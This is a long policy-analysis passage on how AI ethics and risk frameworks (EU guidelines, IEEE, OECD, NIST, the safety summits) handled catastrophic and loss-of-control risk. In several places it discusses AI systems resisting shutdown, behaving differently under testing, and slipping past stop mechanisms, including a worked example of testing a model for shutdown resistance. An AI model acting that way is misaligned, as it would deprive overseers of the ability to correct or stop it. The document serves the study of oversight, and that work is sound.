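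If the report is accurate, the threat would have carried unusual weight, because the group risked publishing its guidelines without the support of two people whose work it had built on. The draft's five ethical principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently) came from AI4People, a project whose framework Floridi and Dignum had written with 11 co-authors. In the end, all the members signed and none published a dissent.

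The mathematician Olle Häggström, who supported the passage but was not a member, worked with Metzinger on some text in the last stage of drafting to try to influence the wording. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls that the effort did not succeed in shaping the final version. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his verdict that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

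The group had planned case studies to try out its assessment list on medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. Smuha explains that the group dropped them because there was not enough time. A loss of content is therefore not in itself evidence of pressure from lobbyists.

### The red lines

Metzinger's better-known complaint is about a different deletion, which concerned "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw them up. They held several workshops and, according to Klöver and Fanta, agreed to prohibit, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that conceal what they are. These roughly match the first four critical concerns in the draft.

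Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and the word "non-negotiable" was removed as well. Ursula Pachl of BEUC said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure of this. DigitalEurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account comes from people who lost the dispute, although two of them describe it in much the same way. The companies evidently did not all agree, since Bergmann worked for one.

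In the December draft, the group already wrote of "critical concerns" and used neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", so the dispute over red lines had at least partly shaped the text before the public saw any of it. Section 5.5, by contrast, was still intact in December and lost its content over the following three months.

The two deleted passages also had different opponents. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including general AI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to join Google's ethics board, which might suggest an industry connection, but he had doubted the prospect of truly intelligent machines for years. On the available evidence, even a group made up entirely of ethicists might have cut section 5.5, so corporate lobbying may not explain both deletions.

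The guidelines kept more of the red lines than of the long-term passage. All four subjects remained as concerns, each with its own explanation. The group also added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged this addition in his slides. The EU later banned several uses of the kind the red lines addressed, including some social scoring, in its AI Act.

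### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called what had happened "ethics washing", which he defined for the European Parliament as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an April 2019 op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces in part, he applied the charge to the guidelines he had just helped to write. He also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be worthy of trust and that a dishonest company with robust AI would behave dishonestly more effectively. In his view, the phrase served to develop markets and decorate an investment strategy.

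Some of this is hard to dispute. In the draft, the group wrote of using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" and of trust as a way to increase the use of AI. A warning that AI might escape human control fits awkwardly in a document with that purpose. The group also delayed its proposals on policy and law, for which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible. It suspended that work in November 2018 for fear of missing its deadline for the guidelines.

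Smuha argues that the critics blamed the group for instructions the Commission had given it. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make binding rules. After complaints about the draft, a small team of members went through it to remove anything that might present ethics as a substitute for law, which is why "lawful" became a separate component. The group also clarified that trustworthiness applies to the people and organisations around an AI system as well as to the technology, which answers part of Metzinger's conceptual objection.

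The events that followed are the best evidence against the charge. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the same group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. It also asked the EU to consider mandatory record-keeping, auditing and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. In July Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation in her first 100 days.

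By February 2020 she had delivered only a White Paper, a document that sets out options for later laws. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked whether the ethicists in the group had been merely a fig leaf. In the English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Binding rules eventually followed, so the guidelines at most delayed regulation.

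Metzinger also had a stake in the matter. He represented the European University Association, and he proposed to the Parliament that 12.5% of the planned investment fund a European ethics hub and a network across the continent's universities. Still, his opinion of the guidelines was more balanced than the label suggests. He called them a compromise of which he was "not proud" and also the best in the world on the subject.

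The members who most strongly opposed section 5.5 seem to have thought it was wrong. The charge of ethics washing, fair or not, does not explain what happened to the section, because ethics washing is a strategy for avoiding regulation and nobody in 2019 was about to regulate self-improving AI.

### The requirements and the assessment list

The practical core of the guidelines is a set of seven requirements for AI systems:

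1. human control of AI systems, and respect for people's own choices
2. robustness and safety
3. protection of privacy and sound management of data
4. transparency
5. fair treatment of different groups, including accessible design
6. benefit to society and the environment
7. accountability

None of them depends on the long-term passage, so a company following the guidelines would have had the same things to do if the group had deleted the paragraph and footnote 76.

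Catastrophic risk was also absent from the operative part of the December draft, including its ten requirements. The draft's summary of the chapter on principles includes an instruction to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern", but section 5.5 led to nothing more specific. The changes between December and April therefore removed an explanation and a request for research money, but no safeguard.

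Some of the draft's requirements come close to addressing catastrophic risk. In the requirement on human oversight, the group wrote that an AI system with more autonomy needs more testing and stricter governance. It also wanted AI systems to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", which is close to the problem Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. In the requirement on safety, it asked developers to minimise unintended consequences. In principle, a developer could apply these requirements to a very capable system.

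One of the group's accompanying questions is whether there is a "stop button" for AI that learns by itself. A stop button is enough for a machine that has no reason to prevent its use. But the kind of system Bostrom had described to the White House has an incentive to resist interruption, and the group did not ask whether the button would still work on such a system. It also did not ask whether a system might behave differently during testing, or whether a successor would keep the same goals, although its own footnote had raised that possibility. The questions on robustness are about attacks, accuracy, reproducible results and fallback plans.

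The group revised the assessment list after a pilot with more than 350 participants and presented the final version on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The revision kept the same structure. The website for AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a tool for checking an AI system against the seven requirements, and there is no eighth heading for the long-term concerns from section 5.5. The list was also optional. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that organisations could add or ignore items as they saw fit, and that no certification scheme existed to show that they had used the list.

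## How common the omission was: IEEE, the OECD and surveys of AI principles

The European guidelines could have been a special case, since two members of the expert group reportedly threatened to leave over the long-term passage. The guidelines can be compared with the dozens of other sets of AI principles that companies, professional bodies and governments published in the same years. Some of these also went through several versions, and researchers have surveyed large samples of them.

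### The Asilomar principles

One of the earliest lists of AI principles gave catastrophic risk a principle of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference on beneficial AI that researchers and others attended in Asilomar, California. It has 23 principles and more than 5,700 signatures, over 1,000 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Principle 21 says that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". By that standard, even a small chance of human extinction would justify a large effort. This conflicts with the White House's view, published months earlier, that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

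Two neighbouring principles are nearly as direct. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts disagree about those limits. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.

The institute is concerned with extreme risks, so its list is a demanding standard for other documents. It is still useful because the first 18 principles cover much of what later frameworks contain, including safety, transparency, privacy, human control and shared benefits. The signatories evidently saw no conflict in covering both those subjects and extinction. However, all five principles on the distant future come at the end, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", so an organisation that found them far-fetched could adopt the other 18 unchanged.

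### The missing chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE is an engineering association with more than 400,000 members that also writes technical standards. In December 2016 it asked for public comments on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft guide to AI ethics written by more than 100 experts. One of the guide's eight main chapters is about the safety of general AI and superintelligence.

The committee responsible for the chapter first framed the risk as one of accidents, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and warning that "unanticipated or unintended behavior becomes increasingly dangerous" as systems become more capable. But it also included the argument, largely avoided in *Concrete Problems*, that very capable systems will tend to seek resources and preserve themselves.

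Much of the committee's advice follows from that argument. It wanted AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning they let their operators shut them down or modify them, and help them do so if it is difficult. It recommended testing potentially unsafe systems in closed environments, but only as a backup. The committee would not call a system "safe by design" if it had strong incentives to manipulate its operators and failed to do so only because engineers had restricted its possible actions.

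The committee also urged developers to think about safety before choosing how to build a system, because changing methods later may be very hard. Its example was the programming language C, whose developers chose a compact way to mark where a piece of text ends. The choice saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. For projects aiming at very capable AI, the committee proposed review boards that would decide in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction.

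None of this was binding, but it was more specific than the long-term passages in the White House plans or the European draft. IEEE released a second version in December 2017, according to *EADv2 Feedback*, its collection of public comments on that version. An outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017) shows that the second version kept the chapter, with the same title and almost the same first issue.

The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which followed in 2019, has 11 chapters, none of them on general AI. In the acknowledgements, IEEE writes that "for timing reasons" it could not include chapters from the committees on general AI and superintelligence, on autonomous weapons, and on extended reality (which covers virtual and augmented reality). The three chapters still had to complete IEEE's review, after which IEEE might add them to the guide or publish them elsewhere.

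This explanation is plausible. Extended reality is not a forbidden subject, and IEEE thanked the committee on general AI for its "ongoing work". Richard Mallah, one of that committee's two chairs, also sat on the project's executive committee, so the chapter had a supporter near the top. But the explanation leaves open why the chapter was late. General AI and autonomous weapons had both had chapters since 2016, and experts are divided on both subjects. Disagreement may have slowed the review, although IEEE's account contains no hint of a dispute like the one in Brussels.

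Engineers who read the finished guide found less about catastrophic risk than readers of the drafts had, which is dilution even if the only cause was a deadline. The 2019 summary mentions possible harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, economic damage, threats to critical infrastructure and long-term effects on social well-being, but not loss of control.

It could also have had practical consequences, since IEEE expected to turn parts of the guide into formal standards. By December 2016 IEEE had approved three standards projects inspired by the initiative. They covered ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy, and none was specifically about general AI.

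### What the OECD principle requires

In May 2019, ministers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI standard agreed between governments. The leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it the following month. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. It is not legally binding, but governments that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

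The fourth principle, "robustness, security and safety", uses the language of reliability. It calls for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they work properly in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks. In 2019 the principle also covered risk management and traceability, which means keeping track of data, processes and decisions so that people can analyse what a system did.

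Principle 6 of the Asilomar list, that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", is very similar to the OECD's fourth principle. The OECD may not have borrowed the phrase, which is ordinary engineering language. But the OECD has no counterpart to Asilomar's principle 21. A government could decide that a risk of human extinction is "unreasonable" and apply the fourth principle to it, but the text contains no instruction to do so.

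Ministers revised the principles in May 2024 and moved traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability. They also added two paragraphs to the fourth principle, the first of which is about the integrity of information. Under the second, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", that allow people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

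The second addition is the closest the OECD comes to addressing loss of control, and it would be useful in a real emergency. It is still weaker than what IEEE's committee asked for in 2016, which was systems that do not resist being shut down. The OECD asks only for a way to shut them down. The European assessment list's question about a stop button also leaves out whether the system would resist. As examples of risks that organisations should manage, the revised OECD text lists harmful bias, threats to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and risks to labour and intellectual property rights.

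The OECD seems to have left out catastrophic risk on purpose. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The organisation covers those scenarios in other ways, such as by studying likely medium-term developments. The post presents its authors' views, not an official position, but it offers a reasonable defence, which is that principles need to be usable now and foresight is a separate job. However, governments write the principles into national policy, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them by 2024, while foresight studies carry no such commitment.

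### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with ethical principles for AI. They searched four online collections, followed up Google results and references, and kept adding documents until 23 April 2019. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. One researcher labelled every relevant passage, producing 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into 11 broad principles.

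| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Safety falls under the principle of non-maleficence, and 71% of the documents express some concern about safety or harm. Jobin and colleagues found that "harm" mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. Less common meanings included loss of trust, loss of skills, and technology advancing faster than regulation. Neither general AI nor existential risk appears among the labels they list under the 11 principles.

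The preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 prominent guidelines and reports that none of them discuss malevolent general AI or existential threats, which it calls the "most striking" omission. The journal version (Hagendorff, 2020) covers 22 guidelines and still reports that they do not discuss general AI, but it calls the omission justifiable because the technology is "purely speculative". It also concedes that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so guidelines could at least consider banning some kinds of research.

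The claim that no guideline discusses the subject is wrong. Hagendorff counted an issue if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, or mentioned it briefly in a very short text. By that rule, at least five of the 22 documents qualify:

| Document in the sample | Words | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | 22,787 | A passage on superintelligence and extinction, which officials then set aside |
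| IEEE draft, 2016 | 40,915 | A chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles, 2017 | 646 | Five principles on longer-term issues, one naming existential risk |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | 441 | Commitments on developing general AI safely |
| European guidelines | 16,546 | A subsection in the draft, or a paragraph and a footnote in the final text |

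The five documents make up 23% of the 22 in Hagendorff's survey. In the larger survey, by Jobin and colleagues, the count is at least six of 84, or 7%: the final European guidelines, the White House report, the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter, IEEE's second version and the 2016 White House research plan, which has a passage on self-improving AI. Both figures are minimums based on well-known documents, and someone who read all 84 with the question in mind would probably find more. Hagendorff's figure is higher largely because that survey selected guidelines that had been influential internationally, while Jobin and colleagues included every document that met their criteria, such as the ethics codes of a Finnish bank and a video-game software company.

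Most documents in these samples may well have omitted catastrophic risk, but several of the best known included it. The European group covered the risk better than the OECD, which never mentions it, and better than IEEE's 2019 edition, which dropped an entire chapter. The European case was more typical in that no requirement in the final text depended on the long-term passage.

Hagendorff suggested that guidelines omit general AI because most of their authors have a background in computer science, and "real" experts find the idea rather absurd. In his view, fear of general AI is more common among people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. This fits the scepticism of some researchers who wrote to the White House in 2016, but it does not explain why an engineering association wrote the most detailed chapter on the subject, or why so many AI researchers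 signed the Asilomar principles.

### What a count can miss

Researchers can overlook a subject if their categories have no place for it. Jobin and colleagues built their categories from the documents themselves, a sensible way to avoid imposing a theory. One of their labels for non-maleficence, "non-subversion", is also the title of Asilomar principle 17, so they had probably read the list closely. Yet when they discuss particular harms, they cite the Asilomar principles among documents that warn of cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, and they never mention principle 21. Hagendorff's table has 22 issues, such as privacy and the future of employment, but no row for general AI, so the statement in the text that nobody discussed it is not based on a tally.

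A keyword search would not solve the problem, because it would miss the most thorough treatment in either sample. IEEE's 2016 chapter discusses systems that seek resources, preserve themselves and resist correction, but its text never uses "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". A keyword search would find the White House report, which used the word "extinct" but set the concern aside.

Every document also counts equally, regardless of length. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's principles are 75 words long and IEEE's first edition has more than 108,000. A 75-word list has to leave out most topics, so the absence of superintelligence from it means little. A count doesn't show how documents are related, either. IEEE's 2016 draft and 2019 edition are separate entries, so a count would record one mention and one omission without showing that IEEE removed the chapter after the draft.

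Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of what developers did. Hagendorff asked whether ethics guidelines influence decisions in AI and answered "No, most often not", because people who ignore them face few consequences. That applies to privacy and fairness as much as to extinction. But engineers already had tools for making models fairer and protecting personal data, and some companies offered these tools to customers, so work on those subjects could continue without the guidelines.

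## The US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework

Most of the principles Hagendorff surveyed set out values but left developers to work out how to apply them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, tried to describe the practical work involved. Congress had called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like.

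According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months. The contributors included researchers who worried about catastrophe, and the finished text has one sentence about "catastrophic risks". The drafts and comments that NIST published show how that sentence developed and which of the researchers' other requests failed.

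### Seven qualities and four functions

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The most basic is validity and reliability, meaning that a system does its intended job correctly and consistently. The other six depend on it: safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. Organisations have to balance the seven, because improving one can weaken another. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce.

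The section on safety is a clear case of accident framing. Following an international standard, NIST calls a system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". It recommends simulation, testing, live monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. It also advises developers to learn from transport and health care, and to document risks using "empirical evidence of incidents". This approach works for self-driving cars because they crash often enough for engineers to learn from the incidents, but it offers little help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

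The practical part of the framework, called the Core, has four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: its policies, training, lines of responsibility and culture.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, who will use it, and what good and harm it could do.
- **Measure** means testing the system and tracking the risks found in mapping.
- **Manage** means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead.

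NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of a result. For example, the result in subcategory Map 1.5 is that an organisation has determined and documented its "risk tolerances", or how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

That subcategory matters because NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be, but each organisation sets its own limit unless a law, regulation or professional standard has already set one. NIST left the limit open because it was writing for hospitals, banks and software companies at once, and Congress had not asked it to regulate any of them. If Congress later set a limit for the most dangerous systems, companies could use it directly in the framework, but until then the companies that build those systems set their own.

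### The sentence on catastrophic risks

The March 2022 initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* did not contain the word "catastrophic". NIST wrote only that some systems may present unacceptable risks, in which case the question is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy them "at all".

The second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, from August 2022, introduced the word "catastrophic". In some cases where a system presents "the highest risk", NIST wrote, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can sufficiently mitigate the danger. Its examples were cases where negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

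Version 1.0 has nearly the same sentence, but several small changes affect its meaning. NIST strengthened it by dropping the word "some" and replacing "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels". A company's highest risk may be modest, but NIST now counted catastrophic risk as unacceptable, which is the closest it comes to setting a risk tolerance for others. NIST also loosened the wording by letting work resume once the risks are sufficiently "managed" instead of "mitigated". Under the Manage function, one permitted response to a risk is to accept it, though NIST can hardly have meant that a company may accept an unacceptable risk.

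NIST also moved the sentence from the passage on risk tolerance to the one on setting priorities. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade had objected in the margin of the second draft that priorities come from measuring risk, not from tolerating it, so NIST may have moved the sentence just to tidy the text.

In both versions, the sentence on catastrophic risks appears in the main text, in Part 1, which explains how to think about risk. None of the 72 subcategories of the Core, in Part 2, repeats the sentence or mentions catastrophe. The closest is Manage 1.1, under which an organisation determines whether development or deployment "should proceed", but NIST gives no criterion for that decision.

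The initial draft included, as a subcategory under Map, the criterion that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, "and risks can be assessed and managed". Ideally, an independent third party or experts from outside the development team would make that judgment. A company could not honestly say this of a model whose worst dangers nobody yet knows how to measure. In version 1.0, the company only has to examine and document the benefits and costs. Between the first draft and the last, NIST added a warning about catastrophe to the explanatory part, but removed a test from the practical part that a catastrophically dangerous system would probably have failed.

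NIST also did not define "catastrophic". Its older guide to assessing security risks uses the term broadly. Under a definition that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted from that guide, an event can be severe or catastrophic if it kills people, causes major financial loss, or stops an organisation from performing one of its main functions. A reader could therefore take the sentence to be about a hospital chain going bankrupt. It also covers mass death and loss of control, but without mentioning either.

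### What the researchers asked for

The Berkeley group had written to NIST at every stage since 2021. Its members also wrote a manual, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), that organisations could use alongside NIST's framework. The manual's subtitle, "Towards Standards Addressing AI Catastrophic Risks", was more explicit about catastrophic risk than most of what such researchers had sent to governments.

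The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also commented on the initial draft. It asked NIST to put more emphasis on low-probability, high-impact risks, "especially catastrophic risks to society". NIST added the sentence on catastrophic risks in the next draft, possibly in response to comments like this one.

In September 2022 Barrett, Hendrycks and three colleagues commented on the second draft. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep the new sentence, citing precedent rather than superintelligence. NIST's cybersecurity framework refers readers to a catalogue of controls, which refers them to the older risk guide. That guide already has a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect", so the word was not new to the agency. This was a clever argument to make to officials wary of novelty, but it tied "catastrophic" to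 the guide's broad meaning.

The table sets the main requests of both groups beside version 1.0.

| Request | Result in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Keep the sentence on catastrophic risks | Kept, with the changes described above |
| Mention abuse and misuse in the passage on security | Added |
| Make clear that safety tests come before release | Added: the system "to be deployed" must be shown to be safe |
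| Map other beneficial uses of a system | Present in Map 1.1 |
| Map the ways people could misuse a system | In no subcategory |
| Measure all identified risks, not only the most significant | Partly: start with the most significant, and document any that go unmeasured |
| Plan a response to every identified risk | No: only to those "deemed high priority" |
| Make misuse a characteristic of its own | No |
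| Add a principle on alignment with human values and intentions | No |

The change to the safety tests was a real gain, because the older wording about a "deployed product" could have let a company release first and test afterwards. Most of the other successes were matters of phrasing. On the mapping of uses, NIST's final text includes only the half of the request that helps a company find new business, not the half that would make it check for dangerous customers. The introduction to the Map function mentions anticipating the risks of use "beyond intended use", but no subcategory covers this.

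NIST wrote in its summary that responsible AI practices can help "align the decisions" about a system with its intended aim and values, meaning the decisions of the people who design and use it. The Centre for the Governance of AI had wanted a principle about alignment with human values and intentions, which is close to the problem of an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The Berkeley researchers' most direct material was for the Playbook, a companion website where NIST suggests actions for each subcategory. They wanted companies to ask what "perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objectives might encourage. They also listed features that could lead to catastrophe for society, including failures that affect many essential services at once, large harms from badly specified goals, and AI that helps to improve other AI by writing code. For the last, they quoted the warning in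 DeepMind's paper on its code-writing program AlphaCode that coding ability could lead to systems that "recursively write and improve themselves".

Version 1.0 of the framework contains nothing like this. NIST even suggests that a system may deserve lower priority at first if it interacts only with other computer systems and was trained on data that are not sensitive, though it adds that such systems still need regular assessment because they can affect safety downstream. A model that writes code for AI research could fit this low-priority description, yet it is the sort of system the Berkeley researchers most wanted to flag.

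NIST also lets anyone write a "profile", which adapts the framework to a particular industry or kind of system. The Berkeley group went on to write profiles for general-purpose AI. Like the framework, these are voluntary for companies.

### A dangerous model in the four functions

Suppose a company has trained a very capable general-purpose model. Some of its staff suspect that the model could help someone make a biological weapon and that it might resist being shut down. The company decides to follow all 72 subcategories of the framework, which is more than NIST expects of anyone.

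Under Govern, the company assigns responsibility for AI risks and trains its staff. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about the model (Govern 2.3), which makes it harder for them to blame someone else if something goes wrong later. The company also sets up ways to test systems, identify incidents and share information (Govern 4.3), listens to people outside the development team (Govern 5.1), and plans how to retire the model safely (Govern 1.7).

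Next, the company maps the model's effects on individuals, organisations and society. Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact", based on expected use, experience with similar systems, public reports of incidents, outside comments or other data. Making a weapon is not an expected use, and a new ability has no history of incidents. The company will list the two dangers if the worried employees mention them or if it consults a biologist who does. Otherwise, it can complete this step without them, and most of the later steps apply only to risks that somebody has identified.

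If both dangers are on the list, the company has to evaluate the model for safety regularly under Measure and show that it is safe before release, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance (Measure 2.6). People who did not build the model must take part in regular assessments (Measure 1.3). For the biological danger, testers might compare how well volunteers plan laboratory work with and without the model's help. For the other danger, they might give the model tasks that it can finish only by preventing a shutdown.

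If a model lets itself be shut down in all 300 trials, the testers still cannot confidently rule out that it resists just under 1% of the time, because a model that resists 1% of the time would pass 300 independent trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Over a million real shutdowns, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures. Even this estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. NIST acknowledges that laboratory results may differ from risks in the real world, and Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques. The company only has to consider ways of tracking these risks and does not have to wait until it can measure them.

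Under Manage, the company decides whether to release the model. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model will contribute to a biological attack with mass casualties. If its documented tolerance for such an event is 1 in 10,000, it cannot release the model as it stands. A rival whose tolerance is 1 in 100 can release an identical model with identical test results, and both companies have fully followed the Core. Only the sentence in Part 1 suggests that the rival should stop too, and the rival can reply that a 1 in 1,000 chance does not mean a catastrophic risk is "present".

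A company also has a reason to set its tolerance too high. NIST advises organisations to treat AI risks as part of their general risk management. In a note on the initial draft, McClean warned that such programmes are designed to find risks to the business, so they could lead it to overlook harm to others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being responsible for an attack that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $5 billion for the world but at most $50 million for the owners, who cannot lose more than the company is worth. A $200 million safeguard that removes the danger would save the world far more than it costs, but its price is at least four times the owners' expected loss. This gap exists whenever a disaster could cost more than the company responsible can pay.

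NIST tells organisations to examine effects on society, so the company would have the larger figure in its files. But Manage 1.4, on documenting the risks that remain after precautions, covers only risks to end users and to whoever acquires the system, and most victims of a biological attack would be neither.

Manage 2.4 is the subcategory most relevant to shutdown. Under it, a company needs working mechanisms, and people assigned to use them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not behave as intended. This goes further than the stop button in the European assessment list because someone has to be responsible for it. One could argue that a switch the model can get around is not a working mechanism, so the company would have to test whether the model resists shutdown. NIST does not spell this out, and a company could read the subcategory as requiring only ordinary shutdown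 equipment.

By the end of the process, the company would have run serious tests before release, recorded its reasons and made executives responsible for the decision. The European guidelines and the OECD principles would have secured considerably less. But the company would not have had to get anyone's approval, inform the government or stop at any level of danger it had not chosen itself.

### The generative AI profile and the revision

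In July 2024 NIST added a profile to its framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. One is information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others include confabulation (false statements presented as fact), harmful bias, loss of data privacy, obscene content, environmental impacts and breaches of intellectual property.

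The profile fills one of the gaps in the example, because a company that uses it has to consider biological weapons when completing the Map function. NIST listed the risks alphabetically, so it did not rank biological weapons that could kill millions above copyright infringement, but a company that followed Measure 1.1 would still start with the most significant risks.

Of the two dangers in the example, NIST named the one in which a person uses AI to do harm, but it has no entry for loss of control. The closest heading is "human-AI configuration", which in the framework means the division of roles between people and AI systems, from fully manual to fully autonomous. That could include a system that people are unable to correct, but a company would have to think of that case itself.

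In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Of these, only diversity, equity and inclusion appears by name in version 1.0, mainly in a category on the make-up of the workforce. The other two are closer to topics in the generative AI profile, which it calls "information integrity" and "environmental impacts". The instruction did not cover the sentence on catastrophic risks or the entry on weapons. The administration was cutting topics that had entered the trustworthy AI agenda as concerns about social harm, so this did not dilute the treatment of catastrophic risk, although a revision gives NIST an opportunity to change any sentence.

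That revision has been slow. In June 2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* still carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August NIST described the new version on a second page as in progress. In April, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The Berkeley researchers had listed failures in essential services among the possible causes of catastrophe in 2022, so the finished profile could address some of the same risks, whether or not NIST uses the word "catastrophe".

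On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but left legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* By the next day NIST had updated its main AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), although the risk framework was still listed there under its old name. In November NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", which is about ordinary computer security. Other agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In 2016 White House officials had used "superintelligence" for machines that might leave humanity extinct, but a search for the word in federal documents will now also return material about chatbots and school competitions.

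## The AI safety summits and institutes, 2023 to 2026

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, left each company to decide how much catastrophic risk it would accept. In November 2023, governments met to discuss such risks at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Around the time of the first summit, the UK and the United States each founded an institute to test the most advanced AI models.

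The closing text of the Paris summit in February 2025 no longer mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of control. Both institutes, by contrast, changed their names that year but kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks, and the British one also kept its work on loss of control. They dropped part of their broader agenda, above all bias.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union began *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) in the usual language of trustworthy AI. They wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and listed fairness, privacy, transparency and bias among the issues to address. They then gave a separate paragraph to "frontier" AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They wrote that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic,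 harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

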